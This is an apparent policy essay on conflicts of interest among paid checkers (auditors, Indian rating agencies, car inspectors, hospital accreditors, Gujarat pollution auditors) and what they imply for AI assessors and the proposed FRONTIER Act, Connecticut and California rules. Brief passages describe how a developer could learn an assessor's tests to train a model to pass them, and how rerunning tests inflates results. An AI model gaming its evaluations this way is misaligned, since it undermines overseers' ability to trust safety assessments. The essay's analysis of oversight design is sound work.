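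One sign was a profit that just met or narrowly beat analysts' forecasts. The other was unusually large accruals. Accruals are adjustments for income and costs that haven't yet turned into cash, such as an estimate of how many customers won't pay their bills. Researchers predict a company's normal accruals from facts such as its sales, and treat a large difference from that prediction as suspicious. Companies that paid their auditors more for other services showed more of both signs, while those that paid more for the audit itself showed less.

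*Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) examined going-concern opinions, in which an auditor warns that a company may not survive. Such a warning can frighten off lenders, so a struggling company has a strong reason to press its auditor not to give one. DeFond and colleagues found that auditors who earned more from other services were no less likely to give the warning. They suggested that auditors' fear of lawsuits and a damaged reputation outweighed the income.

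The two results are compatible. An auditor that accepts a flattering estimate of unpaid bills will probably never be found out, but its failure to warn about a company that goes bankrupt six months later will be obvious. An auditor that cared about its consulting income could therefore accept such estimates and still issue bankruptcy warnings.

Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004), in *Auditor Independence, Non‐Audit Services, and Restatements*, used a more direct sign of failure, which was whether a company had to correct its published accounts. Using fee data for 1995 to 2000, they compared companies that made corrections with similar companies that did not. Fees for designing financial information systems and for internal auditing had no significant link with corrections, though Congress had just banned auditors from selling both to their audit clients. Corrections were more common among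 companies that paid more for unspecified other services and less common among those that paid more for tax work.

Tax work is a plausible exception because it uses many of the same records as the audit. *Determinants and consequences of auditor‐provided tax services*, a review of the international literature, concludes that American studies support the idea that tax and audit work share knowledge, but results from other countries are mixed.

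Quick and colleagues reviewed 124 studies published between 1985 and 2022. Overall, they found no clear evidence that non-audit fees make audits worse, but most studies of how people perceive audits found that the fees reduce confidence in them. Consistent with this, Frankel and colleagues had found that share prices dipped slightly when companies disclosed high non-audit fees. Whether investors were right to worry or overreacted, selling other services can hurt an assessor whose main product is reassurance, even if its judgement is unaffected.

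Although the studies show no clear overall result, their individual findings differ. Quick and colleagues list 14 studies of how often auditors qualified their opinions or otherwise objected to the accounts. Six found that auditors with higher non-audit fees objected less often, and six found no significant effect on the main measure. One found a weak effect in the opposite direction, and one found different effects for different services. If fees had no connection with opinions, six significant results in the same direction would be surprising. But the fees may not have biased the auditors, because the consultants might have fixed problems in the accounts before the audit.

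### Why fees and audit quality are hard to connect

Companies choose how much consulting to buy, and those that buy a lot differ from those that buy little. In an invented example, 100 companies are growing fast and 100 are stable. Accounts look odd at 30% of the growing companies and 10% of the stable ones, and consulting does not affect either rate.

| | Buy consulting | Of these, have odd accounts | Don't buy consulting | Of these, have odd accounts |
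|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing companies | 80 | 24 | 20 | 6 |
| Stable companies | 20 | 2 | 80 | 8 |
| All | 100 | **26** | 100 | **14** |

A researcher who compared the totals would find that odd accounts were nearly twice as common among companies that bought consulting. Researchers can adjust for growth, but not for things they don't observe, such as a manager's taste for aggressive accounting. A company normally has only one auditor, so researchers usually can't compare two auditors' opinions of the same accounts.

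Studies that find no link between non-audit fees and audit quality are hard to interpret. An audit is a credence good, meaning its quality is hard to judge even after it is done, so researchers have to rely on indirect signs. An opinion without objections, for example, might come from a timid auditor, or from a good auditor of a company with sound accounts. *Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* raises the possibility that earlier studies found no link because such signs were too weak to reveal one, or because only a small group of companies was affected.

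There is some evidence of a link in a small group of companies. Knowledge at Wharton's *Do accountants who act as consultants take greater care or cut corners* describes research by Larcker and Richardson, who found a link between non-audit fees and unusual accounting in 8.5% of the cases they studied. These tended to be companies with a low market value, large insider holdings and few institutional investors to monitor managers. An average over all companies could easily hide a problem of that size. But dividing a large sample into enough groups will produce a link in some of them by chance. Enron also fits the pattern badly, since it was one of the largest companies in the country.

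### Consulting and credit ratings in India

A credit rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors rely on the grade, but the borrower usually pays for it. Many agencies also sell borrowers other services, such as advice on managing risk. The best study of whether selling these services affects the grades comes from India, where in 2010 the securities regulator made agencies disclose which of the companies they rated also bought other services from them. The agencies included affiliates of S&P, Moody's and Fitch, the three large international agencies.

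*Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest* (Baghai and Becker, 2018) used these disclosures to study 7,083 companies from 2010 to 2015. Of these, 473 bought other services at some point from an agency that rated them. Their ratings were on average about three notches higher than those of other companies in the same industry. A notch is one step on the rating scale, such as from A to A+.

Large and profitable companies deserved better ratings and were also more likely to buy consulting, and this, rather than favouritism, explains most of that difference. About a fifth of the observations came from companies rated by more than one agency in the same year, so Baghai and Becker could compare the rating from an agency that sold a company other services with other agencies' ratings of the same company. When they also allowed for some agencies being more generous than others, the difference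 shrank from three notches to 0.3.

The gap of 0.3 notches is small, but it was larger where a better rating was worth more. Indian insurers and mutual funds may not buy certain debt rated below AA- or BBB-, so a company just short of a threshold has a lot to gain from a higher grade. Some companies had received a grade just below a threshold from at least one agency that sold them no consulting. Agencies that did sell them consulting rated these companies 0.7 to 0.9 notches higher. Baghai and Becker advise caution about this result because they chose the group partly by its ratings.

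Companies that paid more also got higher ratings. Baghai and Becker estimate that a payment of about 2.6 million rupees ($38,000) went with a rating one notch higher, but that amount looks too low. Each unit of their payment measure, the natural logarithm of one plus the amount in millions of rupees, went with about 0.4 notches, so a full notch would take 2.5 units, or about 11 million rupees. They stress that they have no evidence of anyone buying a rating. Payments from the previous year mattered at least as much as current ones, which suggests that agencies were responding more to a long relationship than to a single contract.

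The bias arose even though the agencies kept their consulting in separate subsidiaries, with rules meant to shield the analysts who set the ratings. The agencies also knew that the names of their consulting clients would become public, so the bias may have been larger before 2010.

### What the defaults add

A higher rating from the agency that sold the consulting could still have been correct. The agency could have learned something reassuring about the company that other agencies didn't know, or its advice could have made the company safer. If so, companies that bought consulting should have defaulted on their debts no more often than other companies with the same rating.

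In fact they defaulted more often. Baghai and Becker followed companies for a year after each rating, using ratings from 2010 to 2014.

| Companies | Average default rate | Extra defaults among consulting clients with the same rating |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.8% | About 1 percentage point |
| Investment grade (BBB- or better) | 1.3% | About 0.7 percentage points |
| Below investment grade | 8.3% | About 12 percentage points |

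The last row is much less reliable than the others, because fewer than 50 of its 6,597 observations involved consulting clients. Among companies with the same rating, those that paid more also generally defaulted more often, though that result disappeared in the strictest version of the test.

This study has an advantage over the research on auditors because defaults are a clearer measure of quality. A rating is a prediction that can be checked against whether the borrower repays, which doesn't depend on the agency's opinion. If anything, an undeserved high rating should slightly reduce defaults by making it cheaper to borrow. The corrections that Kinney and colleagues counted are a less clear measure, because somebody has to discover an error before a company corrects it. A lax auditor may leave more errors in the accounts but also find fewer of them later.

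The test using defaults has a weakness that the comparison of ratings avoids. Whether a company defaults doesn't vary by agency, so Baghai and Becker had to compare different companies. Some agencies sold advice on restructuring debts, and a company in hidden trouble might be especially likely to buy it. Such companies would default more often even if every rating were honest. But hidden trouble wouldn't explain why the agency that sold the advice rated the company higher than other agencies did. Together, the two tests are strong evidence that ratings were less accurate when the agency also sold consulting.

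Baghai and Becker can't tell whether the agencies were knowingly generous or whether companies used the consulting to learn how an agency's rating models worked, then presented themselves in whatever way scored best. The difference matters little to an investor who loses money. Similarly, an AI developer that hired its assessor as a consultant could learn how the assessor designs its tests and train a model to pass them, even if the assessor remained entirely honest.

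### Side income, exposure and losses

A checker that cared only about money would give a soft verdict whenever

profit at stake > chance of exposure × loss if exposed

Suppose an assessor makes a profit of 5 from a client's assessment fees and would lose the client by giving an honest verdict. If a lenient verdict has a 10% chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost the assessor 100, the expected cost is 10 and honesty is more profitable. If the client also buys tools that bring in a profit of 10, an honest verdict would lose the assessor 15, so leniency is more profitable. Raising the chance of exposure to 20% raises the expected cost to 20, which makes honesty more profitable again. But if most of the loss falls on other people and the assessor would lose only 40, the expected cost is 8 and leniency is still more profitable.

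The Indian results fit the first part of this, since ratings rose with the amount a company paid. Baghai and Becker suggest that consulting may matter more than rating fees because its price and scope are easier to adjust, so a client can quietly reward an agency it likes. But rating fees can also create a conflict of interest, which a ban on side services would not remove. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* reports that rating bundles of loans and similar products was Moody's largest source of revenue from 2000 to 2008, and that these products defaulted unusually often for their ratings.

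AI assessors are more exposed to pressure from a single client than Andersen was. The $52 million Enron paid Andersen was about 0.5% of the firm's revenue. There are only a few frontier developers, and one large contract for a monitoring tool could provide much of a small assessor's income.

AI assessors' mistakes are also less likely to be exposed than those of rating agencies. If an assessor wrongly concludes that a model has no hidden aims, the model may not visibly fail for years, or its failure may be a catastrophe. For more ordinary dangers, assessors could make predictions that others can check. For example, an assessor could publish an estimate of how many of the next 1,000 new attacks will get past a developer's safeguards, and someone else could count how many did six months later. After enough of these predictions, others could see whether assessors were too optimistic about developers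 that bought their tools.

Investors bear most of the losses from a bad rating, and agencies have paid for only part of them, often years later. In 2015 S&P paid $1.375 billion to settle a US government lawsuit alleging that S&P's business ties with banks had influenced its ratings before the financial crisis. A small AI assessor couldn't pay anything close to that. If it had $20 million in assets and its mistake contributed to $10 billion of damage, it could lose at most $20 million, so being liable for the full $10 billion would give it little more reason to be careful than a $20 million fine would.

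## Vehicle inspectors, hospital accreditors and pollution auditors

Researchers who study auditors and rating agencies usually have to infer mistakes from later events, such as defaults. A second inspector can recheck a car, hospital or factory, so inspectors' mistakes are easier to find. Many garages repair the cars they inspect, some accreditors sell hospitals advice on passing their inspections, and factories in India have chosen and paid the firms that measured their pollution.

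### When the expert who finds the fault also sells the repair

A mechanic who finds a fault in a car usually offers to fix it, and Anthropic's code scanner similarly combines finding faults with fixing them. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes how an expert seller in such markets can either supply what the customer needs or exploit the customer's ignorance.

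Buying the diagnosis and the repair together often saves money, because a mechanic who has taken an engine apart to find the fault can fix it without taking it apart again. But Karni (2020), one of the two economists who introduced the idea of credence goods, recalls that their analysis predicted that sellers would persistently tend to over-prescribe, or supply more than is needed to solve the problem.

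*Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* describes an investigation in which employees of Sears Automotive Centers in the United States recommended unnecessary repairs in 90% of test cases. It also describes the Swiss canton of Ticino, where ordinary patients had 33% more of the seven most important operations than doctors and their families did. Lawyers' families had about as few operations as doctors' families. Surgeons may have been more careful with patients who could sue, though lawyers may also have been healthier than average.

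Suppose a small repair costs the mechanic 40 and sells for 60, while a large one costs 100 and sells for 160. Either would fix a small fault, but the mechanic makes a profit of 20 on the small repair and 60 on the large one. If the large repair sold for 120, the mechanic would earn 20 either way and have no reason to lie. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that even selfish experts can serve customers honestly if customers look alike before the diagnosis, stay with the expert who made it, and can either verify which treatment they received or hold the expert liable when it fails.

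Drivers can also get a second opinion or avoid garages with a bad name. *Competition in a Market for Informed Experts' Services* (Wolinsky, 1993) shows that customers seeking second opinions can lead experts to specialise in different levels of service. A garage that does only small repairs gains nothing by recommending a large one. Whether second opinions or reputation does more to keep experts honest depends on how expensive another diagnosis is. A second diagnosis of a frontier model is expensive because another team would need weeks or months of access, so customers would probably have to rely mostly on reputation.

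A simpler remedy is to separate diagnosis from treatment, because a mechanic who only diagnoses earns nothing from a needless repair. In a model by the economist Matthias Dahm, customers can't observe how carefully an expert has examined the problem, and this separation always makes the best possible outcome achievable.

### When the customer wants a pass

The temptation changes when the driver has come for a certificate. The law requires the inspection, the driver would like to avoid paying for repairs, and another garage may be more accommodating. An inspector who cared only about money would fail a car that deserved to fail only if

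chance that the driver stays for the repair × profit on the repair > profit on future visits lost

If half of the drivers who fail stay for a repair that earns the garage 100, the garage earns an average of 50 in repairs per failure. If each failure also loses it 80 in future business, it does better to pass the car. If it expected to lose less than 50, the repair work could tempt it to fail good cars.

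For a station that only tests, the left side is zero. Separating testing from repair therefore removes the reason to invent faults but leaves the reason to overlook real ones. It may even strengthen that reason, because the station can't make up for an unhappy customer by selling a repair. Second opinions don't help with overlooked faults either, since a driver can use them to shop for a pass.

Separating testing from repair does solve a different problem. A garage that has charged for a repair will be reluctant to fail the same car on a retest, because that would amount to admitting that the repair hadn't worked. A test-only station avoids this conflict because it doesn't do repairs.

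An AI developer is often in the same position as a driver whose car is being inspected. It wants a favourable report on its model and can usually choose who writes it. An assessor that stopped selling monitors would have no commercial reason to exaggerate a developer's faults, but it could still want the developer to invite it back.

### What drivers reward

Most American states leave emissions tests to private businesses. *An Empirical Examination of Moral Hazard in the Vehicle Inspection Market* (Hubbard, 1998) found that California drivers were generally able to give inspectors an incentive to help them pass through their choice of garage. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (Hubbard, 2001) reports that drivers were 30% more likely to return to a firm where they had passed than to one where they had failed. Demand also responded to a firm's failure rate across all its customers.

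A working-paper version of the 1998 study, *Consumer Beliefs and Buyer and Seller Behavior in the Vehicle Inspection Market*, estimates how much business a garage loses by failing cars. An independent garage that failed one more car a month over the long run lost an average of 5.6 inspections a month. Service stations and new-car dealers lost fewer. If a garage earned $10 on each inspection, an extra failure would cost it $56. If half of the drivers whose cars failed stayed for the repair, the garage would need to earn more than $112 on each repair to make up the loss.

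Drivers seemed to learn quickly. Their behaviour fitted a model in which they start with little idea of their chance of passing at a particular garage and revise their estimate using their last two or three results there. For example, a driver who began by considering every pass rate equally likely would estimate the chance of passing at one half. One pass would raise the estimate to two thirds, and one failure would lower it to one third.

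These figures are better evidence that garages have an incentive to cheat than that they do so. Drivers might avoid an honest garage after a failure because they were annoyed, and the garage might accept the lost business rather than cheat.

*Discretion and manipulation by experts* (2012) comes closer to showing cheating. When a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately, an improvement that legitimate repairs could not explain. The study also found a sudden drop in the number of cars at the legal limit, which suggests that garages were adjusting borderline results so that cars passed.

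Inspectors can stop or repeat a test that they think doesn't reflect a car's true emissions. This discretion prevents some wrongful failures but also makes false passes easy. If a dirty car has a 30% chance of passing any one test, its chance rises to about 66% when the garage can run three tests and report the best. An AI evaluator that reran a test until the model did well would create the same problem without falsifying any results.

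### More inspectors can mean more lenient inspectors

Competition can make inspectors more lenient. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million emissions tests from more than 11,000 facilities. Facilities with more competitors passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. The paper argues that the effect is strongest where sellers have little room to compete on price, so they compete by offering something else that customers value.

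The study shows an association, and facilities with many competitors may differ from others in ways that affect their pass rates. But these facilities are also more likely to lose a customer whose car fails, which fits the proposed explanation, since a driver with ten garages nearby can leave more easily than a driver with two.

This seems to contradict Lizzeri's finding that competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure. The difference is probably in who relies on the certificate. In Lizzeri's model, buyers use it to decide what to pay, so a seller with a good product wants a certifier that buyers trust. A driver only needs a certificate that the state will accept, so an honest pass is worth no more to the driver than a false one.

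AI developers could come to favor either demanding or lenient assessors. If banks paid more for a model with a report from a demanding assessor, good developers would seek one out. If a government required a report but accepted one from any approved assessor, developers would have reason to choose the most lenient. Training more assessors would ease the present shortage, but where developers choose their assessor, it would also give them more alternatives after a bad result. Assessors that accept no payment, such as Transluce in its pilot at OpenAI, can't compete on price.

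The effect of test-only stations is less certain. American regulators once credited state programmes with smaller benefits if the same garages could test and repair cars than if the programmes used test-only stations, based on what they expected separation to achieve. Drivers who can choose between test-only stations can still give their business to a lenient one, so the benefit may depend on how the state assigns cars to stations as well as on whether those stations sell repairs. To measure the benefit, a state would have to send similar cars to both kinds of station and then test them all again.

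False passes harm people who breathe the air near the road. Sanders and Sandler (2017), in *Technology and the Effectiveness of Regulatory Programs Over Time*, used California records from 1998 to 2012 to compare daily air quality with the number of cars that had failed inspection, been repaired and passed a retest. Repairing and retesting more cars made before 1985 reduced local pollution. A garage that falsely passed one of these older cars would have pleased its owner but deprived people nearby of cleaner air.

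### The Joint Commission and its consultants

American hospitals must meet federal safety standards before Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and disabled people, will pay them. A hospital can have a state agency inspect it or pay a private accreditor to do so. In 2003 more than 80% of hospitals relied on the Joint Commission, a nonprofit accreditor.

In 1986 the Joint Commission set up an affiliate, now called Joint Commission Resources, that sells hospitals advice on meeting the Joint Commission's standards. In 2006 members of Congress questioned in a letter whether the Joint Commission could accredit hospitals independently while its affiliate profited from this advice, according to the Senate Finance Committee (2006).

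Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO) had been examining the relationship since October 2005. GAO's *Hospital Accreditation* (2006) found that the Joint Commission had substantial control over its consulting affiliate. The Joint Commission appointed the affiliate's directors, could dismiss them, and approved its budget. Each year the affiliate gave the Joint Commission any assets it didn't need to operate. It also paid royalties of 4.75% to 9.5% of gross sales on the Joint Commission publications it produced.

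The two organisations had kept a "firewall" between them since 1987 and strengthened it from 2003. The consultants had separate offices, telephones and computers. Inspectors could not ask whether a hospital was a client, and if they arrived while a consultant was there, the consultant had to leave immediately. The affiliate could not help a hospital challenge an accreditation decision. An outside review in 2005 found only minor breaches, such as a shared computer folder that some of the affiliate's publishing and education staff could open.

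The firewall stops inspectors from learning which hospitals are clients, so they can't favour those hospitals. But money from clients still reaches the parent organisation, whose leaders would benefit if the standards were hard to understand, or if inspectors found so many faults that more hospitals wanted advice. Nothing in GAO's report shows that they acted on either motive.

GAO interviewed 25 staff members, none of whom knew of anyone suggesting that paying for advice would help a hospital gain accreditation. It also invited 80 client hospitals to talk, and interviewed six. It did not look for biased accreditation decisions, and it acknowledged that its staff interviews couldn't establish whether anyone had breached the firewall. Representative Pete Stark, who had requested the investigation, correctly said it had revealed "numerous opportunities for conflicts of interest" (Credentialing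 Resource Center's *Stark*).

### The new federal rule

In 2018, Medicare's regulator, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), asked for public comments on accreditors' consulting after a *Wall Street Journal* article raised concerns about it. The Joint Commission (2019) accepted that the consulting risked conflicts of interest but said its 30-year record proved that good policies could prevent them. CMS disagreed, proposing restrictions in February 2024 and finalizing them in June 2026. They take effect on June 16, 2027.

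CMS's *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs)* (2026) stops short of banning accreditors from advising the hospitals they inspect. It bars paid consulting, such as mock inspections, at three times:

- before the accreditor's first inspection of a hospital
- during the last 12 months of the usual 36-month cycle between inspections
- in response to a complaint that the accreditor has received about the hospital.

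An accreditor can therefore sell advice for the first two years of each cycle, and a hospital can hire a consultant unconnected to its accreditor at any time. Accreditors that sell consulting must keep separate staff for it, and their inspectors may not market the consulting. CMS can withdraw approval from an accreditor that breaks the restrictions.

CMS concluded that firewalls alone are not enough. It argued that an accreditor could overlook a client's deficiencies to make its advice look effective, or play up those of other hospitals to win their business. It also thought that bias could affect the accreditor's final decision even if the inspection was fair.

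The timing restrictions are hard to reconcile with the firewall. To avoid selling advice to a hospital in the 12 months before its next inspection, consultants need to know whether the accreditor inspects that hospital and when the inspection is due. One commenter complained that consultants would need constant updates from the accreditation side, and CMS agreed. Elsewhere in the rule, CMS suggested that consultants could get most of this information from their clients.

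A 12-month gap may also be too short. In the Indian study of credit ratings, consulting payments were still associated with higher ratings a year later. An accreditor has a reason to keep a hospital happy during the gap if it expects to sell the hospital two more years of advice after the next inspection.

### How much harm has anyone found?

Accreditors miss serious problems. For some years, state inspectors re-examined a sample of facilities soon after an accreditor's visit. In the 2019 fiscal year, 42% of the hospitals they checked had at least one serious deficiency that the accreditor had missed. The rate was 34% for outpatient surgery centres, 19% for hospices and 8% for home health agencies.

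Consulting may have nothing to do with these failures. CMS's averages combine accreditors that sell advice with those that don't. Only four of the nine approved accreditors sell it, so comparing the two groups would be a start, though comparing clients and non-clients of the same accreditor would be better. One commenter noted that two of the accreditors that sell consulting have programmes for home health agencies and hospices. These programmes had the lowest rates of missed deficiencies, which doesn't suggest that selling advice always leads to poor inspections.

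The other evidence is mostly anecdotal. One commenter said an accreditor's inspection staff had aggressively marketed its consulting. A state inspector saw accreditation staff explain in detail to hospital employees how the inspection would work, just before starting it. Another commenter said one accreditor had allegedly approved nearly half of the fraudulent hospices accredited in four states in 2022. None of these reports shows that a facility passed because it had bought advice.

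CMS said it had seen no evidence that large providers that bought consulting consistently did better in inspections than small ones that did not. If accreditors heavily favoured their clients, one might expect such a difference. But large and small hospitals have different problems, so the comparison could easily hide some favouritism.

CMS had good reason to act before anyone had proved harm, because accreditors inspect more than 9,000 healthcare providers a year on the public's behalf and hospitals can easily buy advice elsewhere. But we can't infer from this case how much selling advice distorts an assessor's judgement.

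The new rule will also make bias harder to detect in one respect. According to the hospitals' trade association, AHA, it phases out the repeat inspections and has state staff accompany accreditors instead. The staff can see whether inspectors know their job, but inspectors who know they are being watched will probably behave better than usual.

### The pollution experiment in Gujarat

The strongest evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. In a two-year experiment, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system on some of the plants. It made four changes:

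1. Auditors were assigned to plants at random, so a plant could no longer choose a lenient one.
2. The auditors' pay came from a central source, so a plant could not withhold it.
3. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements.
4. Auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were typically higher. The new system made their reports more truthful and sharply reduced the share of plants that auditors falsely reported as meeting the standard. Duflo and colleagues also found that plants under the new system reduced their pollution.

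For AI, the fall in pollution matters more than the improvement in reports because it shows that better outside checking can lead companies to spend more on reducing harm to others. Most of the people who breathed the cleaner air were presumably not the plants' customers. The plants cleaned up because Gujarat had pollution standards and a regulator that received the reports. An accurate report on an AI model might have much less effect if the model breached no rule and customers ignored the report.

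The experiment changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and who checked their work, but it did not test whether auditors should sell other services. It therefore shows that an ordinary fee alone can badly compromise a checker.

The changes were also made together, so the overall result can't show how much each one contributed. For example, suppose an auditor expects to earn 30 in future profit from a plant that can choose its auditor. Cleaning up would cost the plant 20, so it would pay a bribe of up to 20 for a false report. Under the old checks, a false report has a 5% chance of exposure, which would cost the auditor 100, so the expected cost is 5. Under the new checks, the chance is 20% and exposure would also cost the auditor an accuracy bonus of 50, so the expected cost is 30.

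| | Old checks, no accuracy pay | Repeat checks and accuracy pay |
|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses and pays the auditor | Gains up to 50, expects to lose 5: false report | Gains up to 50, expects to lose 30: false report |
| Random assignment and central payment | Gains up to 20, expects to lose 5: false report | Gains up to 20, expects to lose 30: **honest report** |

In this example, neither pair of changes works without the other. With different numbers, one pair might have been enough and the other an unnecessary expense. A regulator that copied only the cheapest part of the Gujarat system might not get the same result.

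### Which case is closest to AI?

| Case | Who usually chooses the checker | Main evidence | Tests the effect of selling other services? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car inspections | The driver | Records of millions of tests | Not directly |
| Hospital accreditation | The hospital | Interviews, public comments and repeat inspections | No |
| Pollution audits in Gujarat | The plant | Field experiment | No |

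The hospital case is the most similar to AI. Hospitals are complicated, few organisations are qualified to inspect them, and some of those organisations also sell advice on passing. An AI assessor that sold monitors to the developers it assessed would be in a similar position. But the hospital case has the weakest evidence, and the Indian credit ratings remain a better guide to the effect of side services.

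Garages have less in common with AI assessors, because there are thousands of garages and they run a short standard test. But their records are extensive, and they show how customers who want a pass can influence inspectors without offering a bribe. Both the cars and the Gujarat plants also had suspiciously many results just inside the legal limit, which suggests leniency. If developers' risk estimates clustered just below the level that would require expensive safeguards, outsiders would have reason to check the estimates again.

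The Gujarat experiment has the strongest evidence about cause and effect, but its system depended on a second inspector being able to measure the same pollution. Some AI safety claims can realistically be checked this way. For example, a second evaluator can run the same attacks on a filter and count how many get through. But nobody yet has a reliable way to settle a disagreement between evaluators about whether a model has hidden aims, so paying them for "accuracy" could reward them for agreeing with each other.

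## Rules that separate selling safety from certifying it

In the Gujarat experiment, plants no longer chose or paid their own auditors. Lawmakers have usually chosen milder rules, most often for accountants. They have banned auditors from selling some services to the companies they audit, capped the income from other services, made firms separate auditing from their other business internally, or made companies publish what they pay their auditors.

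### Bans and caps on other services

Section 201 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars an accounting firm from auditing an American public company while selling it certain other services. These include bookkeeping, designing financial information systems, valuations, internal auditing and legal advice. A company can still buy tax work from its auditor if the board's audit committee approves it in advance.

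Under the ban, a company can no longer threaten its auditor with the loss of fees for these services, and the auditor does not check systems it designed. The company can still threaten to switch auditors. The ban applies client by client, so accounting firms can still run large consulting businesses by selling to companies they don't audit. But a bank that buys banned services from three of the four largest firms can hire only the fourth as its auditor, unless it ends one of the contracts.

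The ban's effect is hard to judge because Congress created a new regulator for auditors in the same law, and either could have caused any later improvement. Kinney and colleagues found no significant link between corrected accounts and fees for two of the banned services, so part of the ban may have achieved little.

The European Union bans auditors from selling some services to the banks, insurers and listed companies they audit, and caps the fees for the rest. If an auditor has sold permitted services to such a client for three years running, its fees for them in the next year may not exceed 70% of its average audit fee over those three years. For example, an auditor that charged €8 million, €10 million and €12 million for the audits could charge up to €7 million for other services in the fourth year.

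A cap on consulting fees preserves some of the knowledge that consulting can bring to an audit and limits how much income the client can threaten to withdraw. In the Indian credit ratings, larger payments went with higher ratings, so a cap would probably reduce that kind of bias without removing it.

The EU formula would suit AI assessors badly because it compares side income with the audit fee rather than with the assessor's total income. A $7 million contract is trivial to a global accounting firm but could keep a small AI assessor in business. Transluce takes no fee for its pilot at OpenAI, so the formula would eventually bar it from selling OpenAI anything, while an assessor that charged $10 million a year could sell OpenAI $7 million of tools. Another EU rule fits better. If an auditor gets more than 15% of its total fees from one such client three years in a row, it must discuss the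 threat to its independence with the client's audit committee.

### Separate businesses and published fees

In 2020 Britain's accounting regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, asked the four largest firms to run their audit practices separately from their other businesses by June 2024. Consulting may not persistently subsidise auditing, and audit partners' pay should reflect the profits and quality of audit work. Audit partners then gain less when a colleague sells consulting to a company they audit, but they can still ask the firm's tax and valuation specialists for help.

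The firm as a whole still profits from both businesses. Indian rating agencies kept their consulting in separate subsidiaries, but their ratings were still biased. Britain's approach is more demanding because it also changes how partners earn their money, but it is too recent for anyone to know whether audits have improved. In April 2023, EY, one of the four firms, abandoned a plan to split into two companies, partly because its leaders could not agree how to divide the tax specialists both businesses needed. AI companies that both assess models and build tools might have the same difficulty dividing their engineers.

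Disclosing fees is much cheaper but leaves the conflict of interest in place. An investor who knows that a rating agency also sold consulting can trust the rating less, but a potential victim of a crime committed with an AI model has no similar way to use the information. Disclosure does help researchers, as it did in the study of Indian ratings. A public record of what each AI assessor sells to each developer would make a similar study possible.

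### Assigning the checker

Even with all these measures in place, a company can still replace a checker it finds too strict. Having a third party assign the checker prevents this, and was part of the system that made Gujarat's auditors more truthful.

For frontier AI, the main drawbacks would be lost time and weaker secrecy. If an assessor needs three months to learn how a developer's systems work, and a regulator assigns a new one every six months, half of each assessment is spent learning. Assigning the same assessor for three years would cut that to about 8%, and the developer still couldn't dismiss the assessor. Fewer outsiders would also learn the developer's secrets. But long terms allow assessors and staff to become friendly, and a bad assignment would last longer.

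### What AI laws require

American lawmakers have begun writing rules for independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that governments would license or approve to check AI developers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the largest developers to use one. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the bill in July 2026, and it was still before House committees in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It will lapse in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

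Two states have enacted laws on IVOs. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) creates a pilot that runs from October 2027 to March 2031 with up to five IVOs. California's SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) gives a state agency until January 2028 to develop criteria for designating IVOs.

| Check | Compulsory? | Who chooses the checker? | Who pays? | May the checker also sell the developer tools or advice? |
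|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act: IVO assessment | For the largest developers | Developer | No rule | No explicit rule; regulations would define conflicts of interest |
| FRONTIER Act: yearly compliance audit | For large developers | Developer | Developer may pay, but not according to the result | No explicit rule; neither side may have a financial interest in the other |
| Connecticut pilot | No | Developer | No rule | No explicit rule; each IVO submits its own conflict policy |
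| California SB 813 | No | Developer | Developer may pay market rates, but not according to the result | No explicit rule; financial relationships must not affect judgement |

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to "retain" an IVO, which in practice means choosing it and presumably paying it. The IVO would judge whether the developer was adequately reducing catastrophic risks, including those from models it used only internally. At least every six months, the IVO would send a report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time.

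The bill has stricter independence rules for the less important check. The compliance auditor assesses whether a developer followed its own safety plan, and the bill itself bars financial interests and payment by result. The IVO assesses whether the plan is good enough, a question with much more room for judgement, but the bill leaves later regulations to define its conflicts of interest. Those regulations could ban side sales, and there is some basis for a ban because an IVO must show that it is independent of the whole AI industry, not just of the developer it assesses.

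A ban would be particularly useful because the IVO also recommends corrections and then gives an opinion on whether the developer's response is adequate. An IVO that sold monitoring software could recommend better monitoring, sell the developer that software and then approve the result.

The Commerce Department could also order a new assessment to check an earlier one's findings, much as inspectors in Gujarat repeated auditors' measurements. But the bill leaves out Gujarat's random assignment and central payment of auditors. States couldn't easily add these for developers, because the bill would stop them from imposing new obligations on developers in this area.

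In Connecticut, each organization applying to be an IVO proposes its own definition of acceptable risk, so a developer could look for the IVO with the easiest standard. The developer would gain little by doing so, because it can use its verification as evidence only in private lawsuits over injury or property damage, and only for the specific risks that the IVO checked. The state can also withdraw an IVO's approval if a serious weakness in the IVO's methods results in a verified model causing the kind of harm that the IVO claimed to prevent.

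An early version of SB 813 would have given developers immunity from civil lawsuits over harm caused by a certified model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). That proposal failed, but Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much weaker bill on September 9, 2026. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the new framework as voluntary, and courts may treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive.

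A companion law comes closer to restricting side sales. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reports that from 2029 anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with California law must register with the state. Registered auditors can't take a job if they have a financial, business or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. A monitoring contract that provided half of an auditor's income would probably count, but a small one might not. Lawmakers dropped a provision that would have barred auditors from checking a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months.

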